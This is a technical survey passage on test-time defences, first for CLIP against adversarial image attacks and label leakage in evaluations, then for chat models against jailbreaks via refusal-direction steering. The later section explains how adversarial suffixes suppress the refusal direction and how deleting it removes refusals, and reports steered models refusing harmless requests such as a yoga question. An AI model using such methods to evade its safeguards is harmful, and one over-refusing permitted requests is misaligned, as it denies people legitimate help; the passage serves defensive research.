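where each ηᵢ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise and σ sets its strength. It then moves the original embedding towards the anchor and past it:

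f′ = f(x) + α[a(x) − f(x)], with α > 1.

The attacker has tuned the perturbation pixel by pixel, so random noise tends to disrupt it, while the content of the picture survives. The anchor therefore lies part of the way back towards the embedding of the clean image. Suppose the cat phrase has the embedding (1, 0), the dog phrase (0, 1), and an attacked photograph of a cat (0.6, 0.8), which is closer to "dog". If the anchor is (0.7, 0.7), using it directly gives a tie. With α = 1.2, the corrected embedding is (0.72, 0.68), and CLIP classifies the image as "cat" again. With α = 2, it is (0.8, 0.6), which is even closer to "cat".

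Xing and colleagues found that weak noise moves the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean images, an effect they call false stability. Only stronger noise moves the attacked embeddings disproportionately far. If an image is suspiciously stable under weak noise, their defence, test-time counterattack (TTC), changes its pixels to push the embedding as far as possible from where it started. Su and Balogh object that moving away from a wrong embedding need not lead to the correct one, whereas an anchor gives the correction a direction.

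AOM uses σ = 0.1 and α = 1.2 and corrects every image, including clean ones. On 12 datasets, this lowered clean accuracy from 66.5% to 50.6%. *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness* (Brahma and Biswas, 2026) introduces Defend-CLIP, which compares how far the embedding moves under weak and under stronger noise, and applies the same correction only if the relative increase exceeds 0.35. Its clean accuracy on the same datasets was 62.7%.

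### Agreement among altered views

ATAC replaces the random noise with five fixed alterations: a horizontal flip and rotations of 15 and 30 degrees in each direction. For each altered view xᵢ it computes a drift vector, the change in the embedding, and then averages the five:

dᵢ = f(xᵢ) − f(x), d̄ = (1/5) Σᵢ dᵢ.

Su and Balogh treat d̄ as the direction of recovery. They expect flips and rotations to disrupt an attack, so the views of an attacked image should all drift the same way, back towards its true content. A clean image has no attack to undo, and its views should drift in scattered directions. The gate measures this agreement as the average cosine between the drift vectors and their mean:

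c = (1/5) Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d̄).

If c exceeds 0.85, ATAC replaces the embedding with f(x) + 7d̄ and rescales it to length 1. Otherwise it leaves the embedding alone. (Su and Balogh print the difference in dᵢ the other way round, which would push the embedding away from the altered views. The recovery they describe requires the order used here.)

The threshold of 0.85 is high. Five drift vectors of equal length at right angles to one another would give c = 1/√5, or about 0.45. To reach 0.85, vectors of equal length need an average pairwise cosine of about 0.65, or an angle of roughly 49 degrees. The step is also large. Since d̄ is the average of the five views minus the original embedding, ATAC moves the embedding the same way AOM does, but with the average of the views as its anchor and α = 7 instead of 1.2.

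On 13 datasets, ATAC lowered CLIP's average clean accuracy from 62.6% to 60.2%. Su and Balogh report a robust accuracy of 80.9% under ten steps of defence-unaware PGD at ε = 4/255. Robust accuracy so far above CLIP's clean accuracy is a sign of label leakage, in which the attack reveals the true label. Su and Balogh also report that some robustness remains against a defence-aware attacker.

### Setting the strength for each image

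AOM, Defend-CLIP and ATAC all fix the strength of the correction in advance, but the defender doesn't know what budget the attacker used. *ReACT-CLIP*, from August 2026, tests AOM's type of correction with different noise scales σ. A small σ worked better against weak attacks and a larger one against strong attacks, but clean accuracy fell as σ grew. No single σ worked well across all budgets.

ReACT-CLIP therefore chooses σ separately for each image. It adds weak noise (σ = 0.02) to one copy and stronger noise (σ = 0.05) to another, and measures how far each moves the embedding. With d_low and d_high for these two distances, the relative drift is

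r(x) = (d_high − d_low) / d_low.

False stability makes d_low small for attacked images, so r tends to be large. Suppose weak and stronger noise move a clean image's embedding by 0.20 and 0.28, and an attacked image's by 0.10 and 0.40. Then r is 0.4 for the clean image and 3 for the attacked one. The method converts r into a noise scale by a straight line,

σ(x) = 0.03 + 0.042 r(x),

which gives 0.047 for the clean image and 0.156 for the attacked one. It then builds the anchor from ten noisy copies at that scale and moves the embedding with α = 2, twice the distance to the anchor.

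The developers found the line by attacking images from one dataset, Caltech256, at ε = 1/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. For each ε they recorded the average r and the σ that gave the best accuracy, then fitted a line to the four points. They used the same line in every later test. Their main comparison includes Caltech256 among its 12 datasets and uses the same ten-step PGD attack, so it is not entirely independent of the calibration. But the line also worked on the other 11 datasets.

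A second rule decides whether to correct the image at all. Drift alone separates clean images well from strongly attacked ones, but it often confuses them with weakly attacked ones. ReACT-CLIP therefore makes one more copy of the image, with a slight geometric change, blur, noise and colour shift, and compares CLIP's class probabilities for the original, p, with those for the copy, q. If m is the average of p and q, the prediction instability is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

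J(x) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. J is 0 when the two predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. The method corrects the image only if r(x) + J(x) ≥ 0.7.

Defend-CLIP's gate would correct the clean image with r = 0.4, because r exceeds the threshold of 0.35. If the image's prediction is stable, with J = 0.05, then r + J is 0.45 and ReACT-CLIP does not correct it. A weakly attacked image might also have r = 0.4, but if its prediction is unstable, with J = 0.35, then r + J is 0.75 and ReACT-CLIP corrects it.

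The developers measured both gates on images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly. Adding J raised the share of clean images left uncorrected from 74.2% to 95.4%, and the share of attacked images caught at ε = 1/255 from 85.2% to 93.2%. Drift alone did especially badly on some datasets, such as Oxford Pets (photographs of cats and dogs), where it left only 32.5% of clean images uncorrected, compared with 87.4% for the combined gate. Average clean accuracy over the 12 datasets rose from 62.5% to 65.4%.

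The gain under strong attacks comes partly from choosing σ for each image and partly from using a larger α, which moves the embedding further. At ε = 16/255, Defend-CLIP's robust accuracy is 10.6%. Choosing σ for each image while keeping Defend-CLIP's α of 1.2 raises it to 40.2%, and increasing α to 2 raises it to 59.8%. The developers argue that a step this long is safe only because the anchor suits the image.

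### Results against an attacker who never sees the defence

The next table gives the average percentage accuracy over the 12 datasets under ten steps of PGD. The datasets range from everyday objects to aircraft models, textures and satellite images.

| Model or defence | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 66.52 | 3.40 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
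| TeCoA (fine-tuned) | 43.15 | 26.40 | 4.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| PMG-AFT (fine-tuned) | 45.66 | 30.67 | 5.63 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| FARE (fine-tuned) | 54.41 | 22.83 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| AOM | 50.60 | 55.86 | 49.62 | 30.83 | 13.33 |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.70 | 47.42 | 46.85 | 28.14 | 10.64 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.38 | 58.47 | 61.04 | 59.92 | 59.83 |

In this comparison, the attack on AOM, Defend-CLIP and ReACT-CLIP targets undefended CLIP, so the attacker never sees the correction. The attack is applied only to images that CLIP had classified correctly, which rules out label leakage and makes 66.52% the highest possible score in this table.

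The accuracy figures show that the attack falls well short of the worst case. Every perturbation within 1/255 is also within 4/255, so a larger budget cannot raise accuracy if the attacker finds the best perturbation. Yet ReACT-CLIP's accuracy rises between 1/255 and 4/255, and it is still 58.9% at 32/255. More steps also make the attack less effective. On the nine datasets that the developers attacked with both step counts at 16/255, average accuracy was 58.8% after 10 steps and 64.3% after 100. NeuroShield-ViT showed the same pattern.

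The method's design helps explain this, because a longer attack on undefended CLIP produces a larger relative drift, which makes the image easier to detect and leads to a stronger correction. The developers also ran AutoAttack on the nine datasets, and accuracy at 4/255 was 60.8%. But they built that attack against undefended CLIP too, so it doesn't test whether an attacker could keep the drift small or find a perturbation that still works after the correction.

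### Whether the comparison is fair to fine-tuning

*ReACT-CLIP* gives no training details for the TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE models in the table, but their clean accuracies are within 0.2 points of those Xing and colleagues reported on all 12 datasets, so the models are almost certainly the same. Xing and colleagues trained them on TinyImageNet with two steps of PGD at ε = 1/255. The columns from 4/255 onwards therefore test these models at four to sixteen times the ε used in training.

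One of the averages also seems to be wrong. The detailed results list TeCoA's accuracy at ε = 1/255 as 2.49% on both aircraft and flowers, whereas Xing and colleagues found 21.94% on flowers. With that figure, TeCoA's average would be about 28.0% instead of 26.4%.

Training at a larger budget helps a little. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned versions at 4/255 and attacked them at the same budget. Over 16 datasets, robust accuracy was 10.0% for TeCoA, 10.7% for PMG-AFT and 3.7% for FARE, compared with 6.5%, 7.0% and 1.5% for the versions trained at 1/255. Clean accuracy fell by about another 5 points for each. Brahma and Biswas also found that models trained at 4/255 resisted attacks at that budget better. More training data than TinyImageNet offers is also available. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes adversarial fine-tuning on the full ImageNet, with detailed captions in place of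 class names. A fair test of fine-tuning would include models like these, trained at the same budget as the attack.

A more serious problem is that the attacker knows far more about the fine-tuned models. Xing and colleagues gave the attacker the fine-tuned weights, and the two studies' scores at 1/255 agree closely apart from the flowers figure, which indicates that the attacker had the weights in both. Because those weights are the whole defence, TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE were tested against an attacker who knew the defence, while ReACT-CLIP was tested against one who did not. Its 61.04% against PMG-AFT's 5.63% is therefore not evidence that correcting embeddings protects better than adversarial fine-tuning. An equal test would run the attack through ReACT-CLIP's correction, or attack the fine-tuned models with perturbations built on the original CLIP.

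ReACT-CLIP has a real advantage of 11 to 22 points over these three models in clean accuracy, which doesn't depend on an attacker. Better training data might narrow that gap.

A defender can also combine fine-tuning with the counterattack. Xing and colleagues added their counterattack to the fine-tuned models and attacked them at 1/255. The attack used the fine-tuned weights but did not account for the counterattack. Average robust accuracy rose by 2.5 points for TeCoA and 2.1 for PMG-AFT, but by 13.9 for FARE. The same counterattack had added 36.5 points on the original CLIP. The researchers attribute the small gains to fine-tuning, which makes the network less sensitive to changes in the pixels and so reduces the counterattack's effect.

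### Running costs and corrections to the pixels

Unlike fine-tuning, correcting embeddings adds computation for every image at inference. ReACT-CLIP runs the image network 14 times per image: once on the original, twice to measure drift, ten times for the anchor and once to measure instability. It never computes gradients, which keeps the computation per run low. ATAC processes the original and five altered views. Su and Balogh measured the time to process 1,000 images on a single graphics card: 3.6 seconds for undefended CLIP, 18.4 for ATAC and 20.7 for Xing and colleagues' counterattack. R-TPT, a form of prompt tuning that adjusts the text prompt by gradient descent for each image, took 916 seconds.

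Other defences also tailor the correction to each image but apply it to the pixels. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) proposes MAC as an improvement on TTC. MAC makes several altered copies of the image and pushes each copy's embedding away from its starting point, by an amount that depends on how unstable that embedding is. On Caltech101, under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, accuracy was 80.6% with MAC and 26.3% with TTC. In the 12-dataset comparison, MAC's clean accuracy was 66.1%, slightly higher than ReACT-CLIP's, but its robust accuracy at 4/255 was only 33.3%.

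Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, detect attacked images from an activation inside the network. They average the shift that attacks cause at one layer, then slightly edit that layer's weights so that such a shift produces a large response in a chosen direction. If an image's response exceeds a threshold, they adjust its pixels to bring its activations back towards those of clean images. This raised average robust accuracy over 16 datasets from 1.0% to 52.3% at ε = 1/255. The method needs no training but, unlike the embedding corrections, it changes the weights.

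### Averaging over shifted copies

Many vision systems make a prediction for every point in an image. A depth estimator, for example, predicts how far away each point is, and an optical-flow model predicts how each point moves between two video frames. ATAC's flips and rotations would put the activations in the wrong places for such a task. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, avoid this by shifting the image and then undoing the shift in the activations. The name "stochastic resonance" comes from a signal-processing technique that recovers fine detail by averaging deliberately disturbed versions of a coarse signal.

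Let gᵢ shift the image by a few whole pixels, let φ compute the grid of activations at some layer, and let Aᵢ shift that grid back into line with the original image. The defender replaces φ(x) with

φ̂(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ(φ(gᵢ(x))).

The average covers every shift of up to d pixels horizontally and vertically, so the number of copies is N = (2d + 1)², which is 9 for d = 1 and 49 for d = 3. After realignment, the activations from the picture's content are largely the same in every copy. The attacker's perturbation falls differently on the network's coarse grid each time, so its effects tend to differ between copies. If those effects are uncorrelated, averaging reduces their typical size by a factor of √N, or 7 for 49 copies. An attacker who knows about the defence would look for a perturbation whose effects are similar across shifts.

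Lao and colleagues attacked two depth estimators with ten steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. The attack raised the smaller network's root-mean-square error from 0.396 to 0.645, and averaging lowered it to 0.564, reversing about a third of the increase. For the larger network, averaging reversed only 7% of the increase. On another error measure, which gives more weight to large relative mistakes, averaging reversed 68% of the increase for the smaller network and 47% for the larger.

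In optical flow, averaging undid up to 29% of the added error, and averaging activations worked better than averaging the model's final predictions. In segmentation, where the model labels every pixel, a strong attack at 4/255 reduced the overlap between predicted and true regions to 0.5%. Averaging raised the overlap to 9.1%, which is still too low to be useful.

Lao and colleagues also tried the method on CLIP, with an attack that reduced the average similarity between photographs and their captions from 0.302 to −0.025. Averaging over 49 shifts raised it to 0.179, recovering 62% of the loss. Their headline figure of 83.8% combines averaging with adversarial training, which alone raised the similarity under attack to 0.136.

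On CIFAR-10, they tested an attacker who knew every shift and could compute gradients through all of the copies. The network was an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a robust accuracy of 46.4% under 100 steps of PGD. Averaging raised this to 55.2% against an attacker unaware of the defence and 52.4% against the one who knew it, so the defence kept about two-thirds of its gain. The defence-aware attack took eight times as long to build.

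Lao and colleagues add that such an attack on a single full-sized image needs 10.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 0.35, which they consider impractical on standard hardware. But an attacker can process the shifted copies one at a time and add up their gradients, so the obstacle is time rather than memory. Since the network in this test was already robust, the result doesn't show that averaging would protect an ordinary network from the same attacker.

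## Why accuracy under attack can exceed accuracy on clean images

ATAC, which corrects CLIP's embeddings using flipped and rotated views, classifies 80.9% of attacked images correctly on average but only 60.2% of clean ones. The gap is widest on Country211, where the model must name the country where a photo was taken. Su and Balogh report 65.6% accuracy on this dataset under attack and 16.5% on clean images.

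An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, because every perturbation budget includes zero. Robust accuracy against the best possible attack therefore cannot exceed the same model's clean accuracy, which is 60.2% for ATAC. ATAC must misclassify at least 20.7% of the test images when they are clean but classify them correctly after the attack, so the attack would have been more effective if it had left those images unchanged.

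Kurakin and colleagues found a similar effect in 2016 and named it label leaking. They trained an ImageNet classifier on images attacked with a single gradient step and tested it with the same attack. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on attacked ones at ε = 8/255. They concluded that the network had learned to recognise the attack's alterations, because a single step that uses the true label changes every image in a simple, predictable way. When they trained and tested with an attack that did not use the true label, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones. The effect also disappeared under attacks with many steps, presumably because the changes they make are less predictable.

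That explanation does not fit ATAC. Its score comes from a ten-step attack, and nobody had trained its CLIP model on attacked images.

### How the attack gives away the label

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer and simply raises the loss for the true label y. For CLIP, the gradient of that loss with respect to the embedding f is

∇L = (1/γ) · ( Σₖ p(k | x) tₖ − t_y ),

if we ignore the rescaling of f to length 1. Here tₖ, p(k | x) and γ are the phrase embeddings, probabilities and temperature from CLIP's formula. Raising the loss moves the embedding away from the true phrase t_y and towards the phrases that CLIP currently favours. Reversing that movement brings the embedding closer to t_y.

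The formula also applies to images that CLIP misclassifies even without an attack. If CLIP confidently classifies a cat as a dog, the bracket is close to t_dog − t_cat, and the reverse direction points from the wrong phrase to the right one.

Suppose the cat phrase has the embedding (1, 0) and the dog phrase (0, 1). A clean photograph of a cat has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), so CLIP classifies it as "dog". The attacker raises the loss for "cat" and pushes the embedding to (0.4, 1.0). Flips and rotations undo half of this shift, so the altered views average (0.5, 0.9). Moving the embedding twice the distance to that average would return it to its clean position, (0.6, 0.8), and the answer would still be "dog". ATAC moves it seven times the distance, to (1.1, 0.3), and the answer becomes "cat". The false gain in accuracy comes from moving the embedding past its clean position.

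Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (*On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, 2022) distinguish between retrieving the class a model originally predicted and retrieving the true class. A perfect reversal always restores the original prediction, so it retrieves the true class only as often as the model was right on the clean images.

Label leakage can greatly increase a reported score. Suppose CLIP classifies 60 of 100 clean images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify all 100. A defence restores the correct class for 50 of the 60. Through label leakage, it also moves 30 of the other 40 into the correct class, because the attack on them pointed away from that class. The evaluator reports a robust accuracy of 80%. If the attacker and the defence had both left those 40 images unchanged, the score would have been 50%.

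### Taking the label away from the attacker

Su and Balogh suspected that ATAC was exploiting the label and tested this by changing the attack. The table gives average accuracy (%) over six of their datasets. On clean images from the same six, ATAC's accuracy averages 58.1%.

| Attack | How it works | Undefended CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | Raises the loss for the true label, ε = 4/255 | 0.03 | 81.36 |
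| Huge budget | The same, with ε = 127.5/255 | 0.00 | 88.74 |
| Early stopping | Stops at the first wrong answer | 0.03 | 54.13 |
| No label | Moves the embedding as far as possible from where it started | 10.04 | 37.51 |
| Targeted | Aims at a chosen wrong class | 0.21 | 35.44 |

Differences in the attacks' strength against CLIP cannot explain these results. The attack without a label is the weakest of the five against undefended CLIP, yet ATAC's accuracy under it is less than half its accuracy under standard PGD. The targeted attack breaks CLIP almost as completely as standard PGD, but reversing it mainly moves the embedding away from the chosen wrong class, which gives much less information about the right one.

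An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 127.5 can turn any photograph into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could do better than guess on such images. ATAC scored 88.7% at this budget because the attacker instead raised the loss for the true label, which made the label easier to recover.

Su and Balogh write that the anomaly "completely disappears" when the attack uses less label information, which is true of the averages but not of every dataset. On DTD, a texture dataset, ATAC's accuracy was 49.7% under the early-stopped attack and 38.5% on clean images. An attack that stops at the first wrong answer should barely change an image that CLIP already misclassifies. However, Su and Balogh's description suggests that the attack takes at least one step before checking CLIP's answer, and one step may be enough to reveal the label.

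ATAC still helps without the leak, since its 35.4% is far above undefended CLIP's 0.2%. Its lead over other defences is much less certain. On these six datasets, the runner-up, a prompt-tuning method called R-TPT, averaged 32.6% under standard PGD, about 49 points behind ATAC. ATAC's score under the targeted attack is only 3 points above R-TPT's 32.6%, and the two aren't directly comparable because R-TPT did not face the targeted attack.

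### Correcting the same images without an attack

*ReACT-CLIP* measures the leak directly in two earlier defences, AOM and Defend-CLIP, which move an embedding towards and then past the average of its noisy copies. Its developers attacked every image in 12 datasets, more than 140,000 images. CLIP misclassifies roughly a third of these images when they are clean. The developers then applied each defence to the attacked images and counted how many of that third were classified correctly.

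The count was zero with no correction (α = 0) and rose steeply as larger values of α moved the embeddings further. At the worst settings, about two-thirds of the images that CLIP had misclassified ended up in the correct class. The count peaked when the noise in the copies was moderate, because very weak noise barely moved the embedding and very strong noise masked the direction that the attack had left.

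These extra answers raised robust accuracy above CLIP's clean accuracy of 66.5% once α passed about 1.4 or 1.5. With α = 2.4 and the noise level that worked best for each attack budget, robust accuracy was 73.5% at ε = 1/255, 81.9% at 4/255, 80.6% at 8/255 and 85.3% at 16/255.

A control experiment shows that the gain depends on the attack. The developers passed the same misclassified images through Defend-CLIP's correction without attacking them first. Almost none changed to the correct class, compared with tens of thousands after an attack. The correction therefore can't generally repair CLIP's mistakes without the direction that the attacker supplies.

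The peak of 85.3% comes from a deliberately wide search over settings. At its published setting, α = 1.2, Defend-CLIP gained only 3.7 points from leakage at 1/255, 4.5 at 4/255, 2.3 at 8/255 and 0.5 at 16/255. Leakage is a greater danger during development, because accuracy kept rising with α over the whole range tested. A developer who tuned α on this score would choose the largest value available and mistake the leak for robustness.

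### Attacking only the images that CLIP gets right

*ReACT-CLIP* avoids this problem by attacking only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly and passing the rest through the defence unaltered. This follows Croce and Hein, who define an adversarial example only for an image that the classifier gets right. In the example with 100 images, the evaluator would attack 60, leave the other 40 unaltered and report 50% accuracy. Under this scoring, neither AOM nor Defend-CLIP exceeded 66.5% in any setting.

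ATAC's results under AutoAttack fit this account. AutoAttack's standard program never perturbs an image that the model already misclassifies. On the same six datasets, at the same ε of 4/255, Su and Balogh report that ATAC's accuracy was 60.2% under AutoAttack and 81.4% under PGD. CLIP's clean accuracy on these datasets was 60.8%. If Su and Balogh ran AutoAttack in the usual way, most of the 21-point difference is leakage.

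The same figures show that attacking only the images CLIP classified correctly doesn't fully solve the problem. Under AutoAttack, ATAC recovered nearly all of these images. Under the targeted attack its accuracy was 35.4%, so it must have failed on at least 25% of the images, all of which CLIP had originally classified correctly. The restriction prevents the evaluator from crediting the defence with answers CLIP never had, but an untargeted attack still reveals the labels of the correctly classified images, and the defence can use the attack's direction to recover them. Kurakin and colleagues recommended replacing the true label with the model's own prediction, which has the same limit because the two are identical on a correctly classified image.

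The remedy also doesn't account for mistakes that the defence introduces. It selects images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly, but correcting the clean versions can make the model misclassify some of them. AOM corrects every image, and *ReACT-CLIP* reports that AOM's accuracy on nine datasets was 51.9% on clean images and 61.1% under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. Accuracy under attack therefore still exceeded clean accuracy with the remedy in place. An evaluator could prevent this by counting an image as robust only if the defended model also classifies the clean version correctly.

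### Accuracy that still rises with the budget

The ReACT-CLIP paper argues that a defence cannot become more accurate as the attack grows stronger. Yet under the paper's own protocol, with 100 steps of PGD on the nine datasets, ReACT-CLIP's accuracy was 58.99% at 1/255, 63.67% at 4/255, 63.37% at 8/255 and 64.25% at 16/255, compared with 64.59% on clean images. Every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so the true robust accuracy at 16/255 can be no higher than 58.99%.

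Better detection probably explains most of the rise in accuracy between 1/255 and 4/255. Under ten steps of PGD, ReACT-CLIP's gate detected 93.2% of attacked images at 1/255 and 99.8% at 4/255. CLIP classifies about two-thirds of the images correctly, so the additional detections could account for about 4.3 points of the 4.7-point rise.

Accuracy then stays within about a point of the clean figure while the attack budget grows fourfold. Detection can't explain this, because the gate decides only whether to correct an image, and the correction must still recover the right class after a much larger perturbation. A stronger untargeted attack may leave a clearer direction to reverse. This is an inference, but ATAC's drop in accuracy under the targeted attack makes it plausible. Another possibility is that ReACT-CLIP matches the strength of its correction well to that of the attack.

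Accuracy can also rise with attack strength when a defense has no gate to detect attacks, as AOM's did, from 57.6% at 1/255 to 61.1% at 4/255, before falling to 12.6% at 16/255. AOM's fixed correction may suit a medium-sized attack better than a weak one, or the direction left by the attack may again have helped.

The AutoAttack results in *ReACT-CLIP* don't settle the question. AutoAttack includes targeted attacks, but it runs them only on images that the model still classifies correctly after an earlier, untargeted attack. That earlier attack makes undefended CLIP misclassify almost every image, so the targeted attacks run on very few.

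A better experiment would attack the same correctly classified images twice at each budget, once with untargeted PGD and once with PGD aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. The evaluator would use the same noise level for both attacks and correct every image to remove the gate's influence. If accuracy stayed high under the untargeted attack but fell under the targeted one, the correction would be relying on information about the true label in the direction of the untargeted attack. If accuracy stayed equally high under both, that explanation would be wrong. If the rise in accuracy between 1/255 and 4/255 disappeared once every image was corrected, better detection would be its cause.

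## Steering language models towards refusal

In many chat models, one direction in the residual stream separates harmful requests from harmless ones and controls whether the model refuses. A defender can therefore try to counter a jailbreak by shifting the activations along that direction towards refusal.

### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for this direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the residual stream just after the end of each request, before the reply begins. At a given layer and token position, the candidate direction is the difference in means:

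r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests).

As with backdoor triggers, averaging cancels much of what is particular to each input, so r mostly reflects what the harmful requests have in common. Each layer and position gives a different candidate for r, so Arditi and colleagues tested them all on 32 further requests of each kind. They kept the one that best caused refusal when added and prevented it when deleted, with little effect on other behaviour. Later researchers use much the same method. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, uses 450 prompts of each kind and rescales r to length 1.

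When Arditi and colleagues added r to the activations at the layer it was extracted from, at every token, the models began to refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Deleting r made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, so r helps cause refusal. The researchers caution that it may represent something like "danger" rather than refusal itself.

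*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang and Miehling, 2026) found that one dimension is enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and that several distinct directions work about equally well. Even five dimensions were not enough to control refusals in general contexts.

### What a jailbreak changes, and what the vector restores

Arditi and colleagues measured how a jailbreak affects a model's activations along the refusal direction. They took 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B refuses and ran each with no suffix, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction when the request had no suffix or a random one. With the adversarial suffix, they aligned with it about as weakly as they do for harmless requests. The attention heads that normally write to this direction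 had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The experiment covered only one model and one adversarial suffix.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and harmful requests have an average activation of (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1). Their difference is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of an activation h on this direction is r̂·h = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the projection exceeds 4. The defender replaces h with h + αr, which raises every projection by 5α.

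| Request | Activation | Projection | With α = 0.3 | With α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, asked plainly | (4, 5) | 6.4 | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| The same request, as a jailbreak | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | (1, 2.5) | 2.6 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| "List three benefits of yoga" | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.4 |

Without steering, the model refuses only the plain harmful request. A dose of 1 stops the jailbreak, but it also moves the yoga question to (4, 5), the average activation of a harmful request, so the model refuses that too. A dose of 0.3 stops the jailbreak and still lets the model answer the yoga question. The Python question is harmless but sounds violent, and it has the same projection as the jailbreak, so any fixed dose that stops the jailbreak also makes the model refuse the Python question. Their full activations differ, so a gate that uses more than this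 projection could tell them apart.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports the same trade-off in Qwen3-8B, using a similar direction computed by comparing the model with a version trained to resist jailbreaks. The original model refused more jailbreaks when steered more strongly along this direction. It rarely refused harmless prompts at moderate strengths, but refused about 21% of them at the highest strength.

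### Jailbreak Antidote: editing 5% of the coordinates

*Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao et al., 2025) pools the last-token activations of harmful and harmless prompts and uses their first principal component as the direction d. This resembles the difference in means if the prompts differ mainly in harmfulness. But the calculation ignores the labels, so if the prompts varied more in some other respect, such as length, d would capture that instead.

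They then keep only the 5% of coordinates where d is largest in absolute value. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, that is about 205. The edit is

h′ = h + α(m ∘ d),

where the mask m is 1 for the coordinates they keep and 0 for the rest, and ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. They apply it to the last token at a selected set of layers, which they do not list. Finding the direction takes 54 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model, and the edit adds almost nothing to the running time.

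Shen and colleagues conclude that safety information is concentrated in a few coordinates. At the same α, editing all the coordinates damaged ordinary answers much more than editing 5%. However, the full vector is longer than the masked one, so the same α changes the activations more. When they varied α and compared the resulting trade-offs on Llama-3.1-8B, editing 5% did about as well as editing everything. The mask may therefore help mainly by making the edit smaller. The choice of coordinates still matters, since editing a random 5% usually did worse.

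The experiments covered nine models and ten kinds of attack, using 100 harmful requests. The defence rate is the percentage of attacks that fail. A judge model also compared the steered and original models' answers to everyday requests, to measure any loss of ordinary ability. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| Model | Defence rate, before → after (%) | Win rate after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 29.2 → 71.8 | 52.0 |
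| Phi-3-mini | 53.2 → 79.6 | 52.2 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 55.3 → 95.5 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.9 → 99.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1 → 78.0 | 51.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.5 → 78.1 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 61.4 → 100 | 53.5 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 62.7 → 93.9 | 52.8 |

The ninth model, Qwen-1.5-7B, has exactly the same defence rates as Gemma-2-2B for every defence in the paper, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. The scoring was also lenient, because the judge rated each reply from 1 to 10 for harm and only a 10 counted as a successful attack.

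The steering strength, α, needs careful tuning for each model. In one example, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to make the unsteered model answer it. At α = 0.28, the model refused the request but still agreed to write a letter celebrating a colleague's marriage. At α = 0.51, it also refused to write the letter.

For the results in the table, Shen and colleagues reused prompts that had succeeded in earlier studies, so the attacks predate the defence. In a smaller test, they held the edit fixed and ran three automated attacks on the steered model. One searches for a suffix using gradients, one has another language model rewrite the request, and one evolves readable prompts. On Llama-3-8B, the defence rates were 93%, 95% and 91%, compared with 73%, 89% and 78% without the edit. On Llama-2-7B, the suffix search still succeeded 17% of the time. This test is harder than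 reusing old prompts, but the attacks were standard ones that nobody had redesigned to exploit the edit.

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, retested Jailbreak Antidote against seven attacks. The method raised the defence rate from 38.1% to 76.6% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 41.4% to 69.6% on Qwen2.5-7B. On Gemma-2-9B the rate rose only from 30.3% to 41.6%, far below the 78.1% that Shen and colleagues had reported for that model with different attacks. The method stopped none of the requests written in cipher and 1% of those translated into other languages. False refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests rose by 2 to 3 points on each model.

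### Activation Boundary Defense: limiting extreme values

Adding a refusal vector makes most sense if jailbreaks move activations from the harmful region towards the harmless one. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) disputes that they do. It compared 32,507 prompts in Vicuna-7B, whereas earlier studies had often used about 100, and found that jailbreaks mostly formed their own clusters outside the region of ordinary harmful requests. The paper calls the edge of that region the safety boundary and argues that the model recognises harm only inside it.

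To test this, they moved the activations of harmful requests in random directions. The refusal rate fell from over 99%, dropping sharply at a certain distance, which they take as the boundary. But the drop may partly reflect general disruption, since a large random shift can affect a model in many ways. At one distance, Vicuna answered a request for hacking code with the opening slide of a presentation.

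Their method, Activation Boundary Defense (ABD), has no steering vector. It limits how far single coordinates can stray from the average. For a coordinate with value x, it computes

x′ = μ + α tanh(β(x − μ)),

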